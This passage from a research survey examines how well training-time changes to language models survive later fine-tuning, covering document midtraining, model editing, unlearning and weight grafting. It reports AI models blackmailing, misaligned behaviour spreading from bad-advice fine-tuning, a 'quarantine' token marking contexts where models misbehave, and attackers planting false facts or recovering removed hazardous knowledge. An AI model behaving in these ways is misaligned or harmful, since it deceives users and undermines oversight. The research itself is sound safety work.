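A second experiment suggests that later training can erode an earlier change without contradicting it. Baines and colleagues invented "Python 4", a programming language with eight unusual rules, and trained models on documents about it. They then fine-tuned the models on programs that used only four of the rules. The table shows how often the models used the other four when a problem called for them. The control models almost never used these rules, so retention is easy to calculate.

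| Model | Document tokens | Before fine-tuning | After 1,024 examples | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 12B | 22 million | 47.7% | 9.2% | 0.20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 40 million | 39.1% | 8.4% | 0.22 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 40 million | 49.2% | 26.2% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 56 million | 59.6% | 24.2% | 0.41 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 40 million | 40.6% | 10.5% | 0.26 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 200 million | 74.6% | 49.6% | 0.67 |

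GLM kept less than the smaller Gemma 4 31B when both were trained on the same number of document tokens, but it kept much more when trained on five times as many. The amount of document training therefore seems to matter more here than model size, though each version was trained only once.

The fine-tuning programs were full solutions that didn't use the four missing rules, so they may have taught the models to do without them too. The fine-tuned models often found workarounds, such as multiplying matrices with nested lists instead of the language's own operator. A dataset that omits a behaviour can discourage it if the behaviour would have been a natural choice in the examples.

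### Unrelated fine-tuning

Later training data on an unrelated subject come closer to neither supporting nor contradicting what the model learned earlier. One test with such data used constitutional midtraining on Nemotron 3 Super, which has 120 billion weights. Researchers trained several copies of the base model on documents about the values in Anthropic's constitution, using at least 137 million tokens of documents for each. The control got only replayed pretraining text. All versions then went through SFT and further fine-tuning on school maths problems.

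The documents lowered the blackmail rate by 18.5 points before SFT, 18.7 points after it, and 17.5 points after the maths training. Retention was therefore 1.01 after SFT and 0.95 after both stages. SFT made every version blackmail more often, so the documents' benefit would have seemed to wear off without a comparison to the control.

Right after midtraining, the documents also improved the models' answers when a user applied pressure over two turns, when two values conflicted, and when a prompt told the model whether anyone was monitoring it, but these gains disappeared after SFT. The researchers suggest that documents preserve a model's default behaviour better than its resistance to pressure. They did not test DPO or reinforcement learning, and their SFT was far smaller than a production run.

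Unrelated fine-tuning did much more damage in a study of animal welfare. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on about 2,500 documents that linked concern for animals with good outcomes. They trained another copy on a similar number of questions and answers that showed compassion for animals. They then fine-tuned both on general instruction data unrelated to animals. The scores are percentages on a test of moral reasoning about animals.

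| Unrelated training examples | Documents | Questions and answers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 76.8 | 40.4 | 36.4 |
| 2,500 | 47.9 | 41.7 | 6.2 |
| 5,000 | 52.2 | 51.7 | 0.5 |

The comparison model had also trained on pro-animal data, so the documents may have kept some effect even though these figures show no remaining advantage over that treatment. Almost a third of the gap closed because that model's score rose by 11 points during the unrelated training. A separate comparison used a control trained on documents about urban density. After instruction tuning, the model trained on animal-welfare documents still showed more compassion towards humans than this control did (p = 0.009), although the animal-welfare documents never mentioned humans.

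The method of later training also mattered. In another experiment, supervised fine-tuning greatly reduced the compassion scores, but reinforcement learning with a reward for general helpfulness did not, as the theory predicts.

Brazilek and Tidmarsh suggest that the effect faded because they added the documents after instruction tuning. Tice and colleagues started with base models and found much higher retention. But the experiment that compared SFT with reinforcement learning also started from a base model, and SFT still removed much of the effect. The small amount of data probably also contributed, since the animal-welfare documents contained about 5 million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions in the studies where the effects of documents about AI behaviour lasted. Brazilek and Tidmarsh also trained only a small set of added weights, which may make a change less durable than full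 training does.

### Documents that explain contradictory data

A developer may know that later data will reward bad behaviour, for instance because some coding tasks can be solved by cheating. O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*, tried to prepare a model for this. They added a token to the vocabulary to represent a quarantine mode, then trained the Nemotron 3 Super base model on 300 million tokens of documents in which AI systems misbehave in that mode and behave well everywhere else.

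The model next went through SFT on 200,000 ordinary conversations. The researchers then fine-tuned it on risky financial, medical and sports advice, with a system prompt that placed it in quarantine mode, and tested it without the token. If the method worked, the model would treat the bad advice as belonging to quarantine mode, and its behaviour elsewhere would not change.

The model gave risky advice on 21% of new questions, compared with 49% for a control that had the same fine-tuning and prompts but not the documents. On six broader tests of misalignment, the average rate was 17% for the model and 41% for the control. The model still picked up harmless features of the fine-tuning data, such as answering in German or in Shakespearean prose, and used them outside quarantine.

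Tice and colleagues' alignment documents did not protect models against such contradictory advice. The quarantine documents worked better, probably because they explained the bad examples in a way that was compatible with good behaviour elsewhere.

The method also worked in reinforcement learning that rewarded dangerous advice. Without any protection, almost all of the model's answers became misaligned. A model trained on documents covering risky advice, rogue behaviour and misuse gave almost no misaligned answers outside quarantine in any run. When the documents covered only one of these subjects, misalignment spread beyond quarantine in at least one run for each subject.

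However, the boundary did not fully hold. Telling the SFT model that it was in "quarantine", "sandbox" or "simulation" mode raised the rate of risky advice from 21% to between 38% and 51%, although none of these prompts contained the special token. Adding more documents did not reliably help either, since across nine models, misalignment was lowest with 300 million tokens of documents and higher with 1.8 billion. The same method was not consistently effective in a 30-billion-parameter model, and in a 550-billion-parameter model it improved results only on the broader tests.

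Some of the benefit came just from having a special context, because documents in which the token only made an AI talk about baking or the Golden Gate Bridge also reduced misalignment, though by less. Inoculation prompting is a much simpler method in which the developer adds an instruction to give harmful advice during fine-tuning, then leaves it out afterwards. In SFT, it lowered the rate of risky advice more than the documents did and gave similar results on the broader tests. The documents did better only on one reinforcement learning task, where their results were more consistent across runs.

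### A reversed preference can return

Even when contradictory training succeeds, some effect of the first preference may remain. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* tests this with survey questions on which most Democrats and most Republicans give different answers. The researchers fine-tuned 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on a different mix of answers, from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic. They measured each copy's preference as the share of its partisan answers that matched the Democratic majority, so 0.5 means no preference. They then trained every copy again on each of the 11 mixes.

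A second round of SFT with roughly balanced answers removed the first preference in every copy. DPO on balanced answers left each copy close to its starting preference, and a copy with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of opposing answers to become neutral. Both DPO results fit the ideal theory, since preference data that favour each side equally don't push the model either way.

Some copies could not become neutral on any mix when the later training included reinforcement learning. A strongly partisan model may give the same answer in every attempt, which leaves no difference in reward to learn from. An earlier change can therefore survive contradictory rewards because the model never produces the answers they favor.

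The researchers next tried to flip the models' final preferences. For models that ended with a Democratic preference, the table gives the percentage of Democratic answers that changed to Republican. The first two interventions are a prompt instruction to choose the opposing answer and a partial undoing of the last training stage. Their figures come from models with one later stage.

| First preference | Instruction in prompt | Last stage partly undone | Opposing SFT, one later stage | Opposing SFT, two later stages |
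|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 39 | 13 | 29 | 41 |
| Democratic | 14 | 1 | 26 | 28 |
| Republican | 2 | 59 | 37 | 83 |

Models that had switched from Republican to Democratic were the hardest to move with a prompt but the easiest to move by changing their weights. Partly undoing the last stage was almost certain to move them, since it restores some of the model from before the switch. The result for opposing SFT is better evidence. After two later stages, it flipped 83% of answers in the switched models but only 28% in those that had been Democratic all along.

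The first preference had therefore left a latent difference between models with the same final preference. But that first preference came from SFT on survey answers, so the result doesn't show that a preference from pretraining would return as easily. Researchers could test this more closely by retraining the Charter model and its control on Charter choices after the conflicting examples. If the Charter model recovered faster, that would mean the conflicting examples had hidden part of the earlier change without erasing it.

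## Changes written directly into the weights

Editing a model's weights directly, usually called model editing, takes far less computation than retraining. If edits survived fine-tuning and preference tuning, a developer could correct a base model once and every assistant built on it would inherit the correction, but an attacker could spread a falsehood in the same way.

### How an edit replaces a fact

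Each layer of a language model contains a feed-forward module, which processes each token separately. In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) found evidence that these modules recall facts about a subject when the model reaches the last token of the subject's name. They scrambled the name in prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", then restored the original activations one at a time to see which brought back the answer "Seattle".

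Their editing method, ROME (rank-one model editing), treats a weight matrix W in one of these modules as a store of keys and values. The key k is a vector that represents the subject, and the value Wk encodes the model's stored information about that subject. Editing the model to place the Space Needle in Paris takes three steps.

1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that end in "Space Needle" and average the module's activations at the last token. This gives the key k\*.
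2. Search for a value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
3. Add a correction to W so that the key k\* retrieves v\*:

$$\hat W = W+\Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top,\qquad \Lambda=\frac{v_*-Wk_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

The matrix C, which the researchers estimate from Wikipedia text, measures how large other keys tend to be in each direction. Multiplying Ŵ by k\* gives exactly v\*, so the edit changes the output for k\* by v\* − Wk\*. For any other key k, the output changes by that vector times (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk / (C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*.

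Suppose each key has two components, k\* is (1, 1), and C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1 because other facts mostly use the first direction. The key (1, 0) then gets about 1% of the change and the key (0, 1) gets 99%, whereas each would get half without C. ROME therefore stores the new fact mainly in a direction that few other facts use.

ROME works badly when a developer applies it thousands of times in a row. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a base model with 6 billion weights. Only 21% of the new answers were right with ROME, compared with 96.7% with their own method, MEMIT, which writes all the facts together:

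$$\Delta = RK_1^\top\,(C_0+K_1K_1^\top)^{-1},\qquad R=M_1-WK_1$$

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, the columns of M₁ are the values they should retrieve, and C₀ is a scaled version of C. *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) explains that ROME requires the output for the new key to match its value exactly, while MEMIT finds the best compromise between new facts and old ones. With the C from the example above, MEMIT would move the output for k\* only about halfway to v\*. MEMIT also spreads the change over several layers. In GPT-J it uses six, so the first supplies a sixth of the required change, the second supplies a fifth of what remains, and so on until the last supplies the rest.

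Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, replaced this compromise with a constraint. They collected the keys K₀ of 100,000 facts from Wikipedia and computed a projection matrix P that keeps only the directions those keys hardly use, known as their null space. Since PK₀ is approximately zero, adding ΔP to W leaves the old values almost unchanged. The full update is

$$\Delta P = RK_1^\top P\,(K_pK_p^\top P+K_1K_1^\top P+I)^{-1}$$

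where K_p holds the keys of earlier edits and the identity matrix I keeps the update small. In the two-component example, if other facts used only the first direction, the key (1, 0) would get none of the change. After 2,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, 98.9% of AlphaEdit's edits worked on CounterFact, a set of false statements, compared with 65.7% of MEMIT's. All three methods protect old facts from the edit, but none protects the edit from later training.

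### Edits after fine-tuning

In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?* (2026), Cheng, Youssef and colleagues edited three base models, GPT-J, GPT-2 XL and Llama 2 7B, then fine-tuned them on commonsense questions. They measured edit success on zsRE, a set of factual questions, as the share of edits for which the new answer was the model's most probable one. Full fine-tuning lowered edit success by 38.10% of its earlier value, averaged over the three models, two editing methods (MEMIT and AlphaEdit) and batches of 100 to 10,000 edits. LoRA and DoRA, which train a small set of added weights, lowered it by 28.71% and 29.88%, but the paper's tables disagree on which figure belongs to which method.

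The table gives edit success on zsRE for batches of 1,000 edits, in per cent.

| Model | Edit | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After DoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | MEMIT | 99.1 | 84.5 | 85.3 | 98.7 |
| GPT-J | AlphaEdit | 99.3 | 84.7 | 81.7 | 99.0 |
| GPT-2 XL | MEMIT | 77.9 | 43.5 | 45.2 | 81.2 |
| GPT-2 XL | AlphaEdit | 93.1 | 54.5 | 55.1 | 24.7 |
| Llama 2 7B | MEMIT | 51.4 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 10.2 |
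| Llama 2 7B | AlphaEdit | 93.2 | 50.5 | 51.5 | 24.4 |

The effect of fine-tuning varied widely between models. Over all batch sizes, full fine-tuning lowered success by 4.5% in GPT-J and 74.4% in Llama 2. Cheng and colleagues suggest that GPT-J is more robust because the matrix that holds its edits is larger, but by their figures it is only 14% larger than Llama 2's. The fine-tuning data also mattered. In GPT-J with 100 MEMIT edits, success after DoRA was 89.9% with the commonsense questions and 75.6% with HotpotQA, whose questions draw on more factual knowledge.

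These declines may slightly understate the loss of retention, because the answers in zsRE are true and an unedited model knows some of them. Unedited GPT-J got 26% right in the MEMIT experiments. If a control stayed at that level, the fall from 99.1% to 84.5% would mean a retention of 0.80, slightly below the 0.85 given by the ratio of the two scores.

Edit success rose slightly in four of the 54 zsRE comparisons, most clearly in GPT-2 XL with 1,000 MEMIT edits, where full fine-tuning raised it from 77.9% to 81.2%. Some edits that had failed began to work after fine-tuning. For example, one model had been edited to give "English" as the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux, but it answered "United States" until it was fine-tuned, and then answered "English". Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits in the same batch can block each other, so erasing some lets others take effect. However,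 the answers that emerged were common words, and fine-tuning may simply have made common answers more likely. Fine-tuning an unedited model in the same way and asking it the same questions would help separate the two explanations.

AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. With 100 edits to Llama 2, LoRA fine-tuning lowered edit success by 35 points for AlphaEdit and 10 points for MEMIT. Cheng and colleagues argue that fine-tuning can freely overwrite directions that existing knowledge doesn't use. But a plain gradient step changes a weight matrix only along the input directions that occur in the training data, so an edit along unused directions should survive. Fine-tuning may instead alter the earlier layers, so that the subject's name no longer produces the key under which the new fact is stored.

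When Cheng and colleagues froze the edited layers of Llama 2 and fine-tuned only the others, success on 100 AlphaEdit edits still fell from 96% to 72%. The edited weights had not changed, so the drop must have come from changes to the other layers.

The study also reports that fine-tuning every layer removed fewer edits than fine-tuning only some layers, but this is probably an error. The success rates it gives for Llama 2 after fine-tuning every layer, 98% and 90.55%, are identical to its main results for GPT-2 XL, while its main results for Llama 2 with 100 AlphaEdit edits are between 48% and 66%.

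### Why edited facts are lost more often than pretrained ones

Fine-tuning on instruction data is closer to how a base model is turned into an assistant than training on commonsense questions is. In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) edited Llama 3 8B and then fine-tuned it on up to 100,000 examples from the instruction dataset Tülu 3. They compared 50 edited facts with 100 facts the model had learned in pretraining. The table shows the percentage of each group that the model still gave after SFT.

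| Editing method | Edited facts | Pretrained facts |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | 37 | 82 |
| Fine-tuning one layer on the new fact | 63 | 83 |
| MALMEN (a second network computes the edit) | 82 | 82 |

Every edit had worked before SFT. The edits had already reduced retention of the pretrained facts from 100% to about 80%, so SFT itself removed almost none of them. Even with MALMEN, therefore, SFT removed more edited facts than pretrained ones. A 20% loss is surprisingly large for editing a single fact, and the researchers' scoring method may account for part of it. They didn't test DPO or reinforcement learning.

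Neither the coverage argument alone nor low confidence explains why the edits faded. Wen and Zhang removed fine-tuning texts that shared key words with the test facts, so nothing in the data directly contradicted the edits. GPT-2 XL also gave ROME's new answers a probability above 99%, compared with about 60% for pretrained answers, yet it lost the edited facts rather than the pretrained ones.

Wen and Zhang propose that pretraining presents a fact in many phrasings and stores it across many layers, while an edit usually relies on one phrasing and a few layers. Two experiments on GPT-2 XL fit this explanation. ROME's edits survived best when the fine-tuning data consisted of short factual statements in the same format as the edits. When the researchers edited an early layer and fine-tuned only the layers after the 40th of 48, edited facts lasted as well as pretrained ones. Freezing worked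 here but not in Cheng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because Wen and Zhang also froze the layers that produce the key.

When fine-tuning removes an edit, the model often doesn't return to its old answer. Wen and Zhang used ROME to make GPT-2 XL name Apple, not Microsoft, as the developer of Windows Mobile 6.5. The edit raised the probability of "Apple" to 99.2%, but after fine-tuning on web text, "Apple" was no longer among the three most probable answers. "Intel" was now first, and "Microsoft" was not in the top three either. Across their edits, the fine-tuned model usually gave another word of the same kind. Fine-tuning may therefore remove an attacker's false fact without restoring the true one.

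### Removed knowledge after harmless fine-tuning

Unlearning methods change a trained model's weights to remove knowledge. In *Invariance Makes LLM Unlearning Resilient Even to Unanticipated Downstream Fine-Tuning*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested two common methods, RMU and NPO, on WMDP, the set of questions about hazardous subjects. They then fine-tuned the models on six harmless tasks, including school maths and film reviews. The table gives the percentage of questions the models got wrong, so a higher figure means more successful removal. The figures after fine-tuning are averages over the six tasks and three points during training, and retention is calculated from them.

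| Model and method | Before fine-tuning | After | Original model after the same fine-tuning | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr 7B, RMU | 68 | 42 | 37 | 0.16 |
| Zephyr 7B, NPO | 52 | 47 | 37 | 0.63 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, NPO | 73 | 61 | 29 | 0.71 |

RMU at first removed more from Zephyr than NPO did, but harmless fine-tuning undid most of it. A modified version of RMU that Wang and colleagues designed to withstand later training stayed at 65%. Wang and colleagues also used NPO to make a model forget BBC news articles. The model's score for repeating the articles word for word fell from 58.4 to 2.5, then rose to 57.3 after fine-tuning on commonsense puzzles.

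Studies disagree about which harmless data bring back the most unlearned knowledge. *BLUR* (2025), a benchmark for unlearning, reports more recovery when the training text overlaps more with the removed material. In *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026), Yoon, Hong and colleagues found that this pattern largely disappeared when they gave each dataset the same number of updates and compared peak recovery. They also tested a chat model that had learned the names of fictitious authors through fine-tuning and then unlearned them. Training on questions about other authors' names brought the forgotten names back more readily than training on different questions about the original authors. Sentence form seems to matter more than subject in this test, although facts learned in a short round of fine-tuning may behave differently from facts learned in pretraining.

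*Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) looked at changes to individual neurons and found that fine-tuning on unrelated material mostly moved the weights back along the direction of the erasure. This suggests that the erasure had left much of the original knowledge in place. But in *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025), unlearned models fine-tuned on Wikipedia text still had much lower accuracy on WMDP than the original model. O'Brien and colleagues found that knowledge is harder to bring back when developers filter it out before pretraining.

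Wang et al. and Yoon et al. removed knowledge from assistants that had already been post-trained, so their results show what happens when a user fine-tunes an assistant further, but not whether knowledge removed from a base model would return during post-training.

### Grafting a change onto a finished assistant

A change to a base model normally requires a new round of post-training before anyone can see its effect on the assistant. Researchers often avoid this by training the finished assistant on synthetic documents. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, propose an alternative, the grafting method that Baines and colleagues used on Gemma 4 26B. The change to be added comes from training the base model on the documents:

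$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{post}}+\alpha\Delta,\qquad \Delta=\theta_{\text{base+docs}}-\theta_{\text{base}}$$

The strength α is normally 1. Let U(θ) be the change in weights that post-training makes when it starts from θ. The graft and the true midtrained model are then

$$\theta_{\text{graft}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta+U(\theta_{\text{base}}),\qquad \theta_{\text{mid}}=\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta+U(\theta_{\text{base}}+\Delta)$$

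The two are identical only if post-training would make the same update with or without the documents. Grafting therefore assumes that post-training and the earlier change don't interact. It can show what the documents would do if post-training didn't alter their effect, but not whether the effect would survive.

Grafting's main advantage over training the assistant directly is that it does less damage. Directly trained models began to treat invented people and companies as real, even ones that never appeared in the documents. With five sets of documents about false facts, grafting avoided 73% of this effect in Qwen3 14B but instilled the false beliefs slightly less strongly (82%, against 93% for direct training).

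Nutter and colleagues also used checkpoints from the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3. A weight change learned before post-training worked when added to the SFT, DPO and final checkpoints, without making the model's preferences less decisive. Changes learned at any of the later checkpoints made its preferences much less decisive. However, adding the early change to the final Instruct model produced less of the intended behaviour, a concern for animal welfare, than training that model directly (42 out of 100, compared with 57).

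One experiment compared grafting with true midtraining. The midtrained model was the Qwen3 14B base model, trained on animal-welfare documents mixed with web text and then post-trained on 200,000 examples. The control got web text in place of the documents. The graft was the difference between the two models' weights after midtraining, added to the control's weights after post-training.

| Measure | Control | True midtraining | Graft | Direct training |
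|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animal-welfare behaviour (0–100) | 29 | 46 | 72 | 66 |
| GSM8K (school maths, %) | 82 | 92 | 65 | 3 |
| Decisiveness of preferences (0–100) | 18 | 16 | 14 | 11 |

The graft resembled the true midtrained model more closely than direct training did on maths and preferences, but less closely on the behaviour that the documents were meant to teach. True midtraining raised the score for that behaviour by 17 points over the control, and the graft raised it by 43. Post-training may have weakened the documents' effect in the true midtrained model, and the graft cannot reproduce that weakening.

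The overestimate was larger for the constitutional midtraining of Nemotron 3 Super. Nutter and colleagues tested one of the released versions and made a graft from its base-model checkpoints. The figures are blackmail rates in per cent, and the pre-SFT rates come from the original midtraining study.

| Stage | Control | True midtraining | Graft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before SFT | 19 | 0 | – |
| After SFT | 37 | 31.5 | 1.2 |
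| After the final stage | 45 | 32.5 | 0.2 |

Grafting predicted that the documents would lower the blackmail rate by 36 points after SFT, but true midtraining lowered it by only 5.5. With 400 samples per model, even that 5.5-point drop could be chance. Grafting therefore got the direction of the effect right but greatly overstated its size. It is less certain how much post-training erodes the effect, because the original study found a gap of about 18 points at every stage. The version or the test set-up may explain why the results differ.

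Grafting can also underestimate an effect. When Nutter and colleagues trained Qwen3 14B directly on chats with bad medical advice, 15% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned. A graft made from the same chats produced almost no misaligned answers at the normal strength of α = 1, but 15.8% at α = 3. The right strength depends on the data, and finding the strength that matches true midtraining would require the full post-training run that grafting is designed to avoid.
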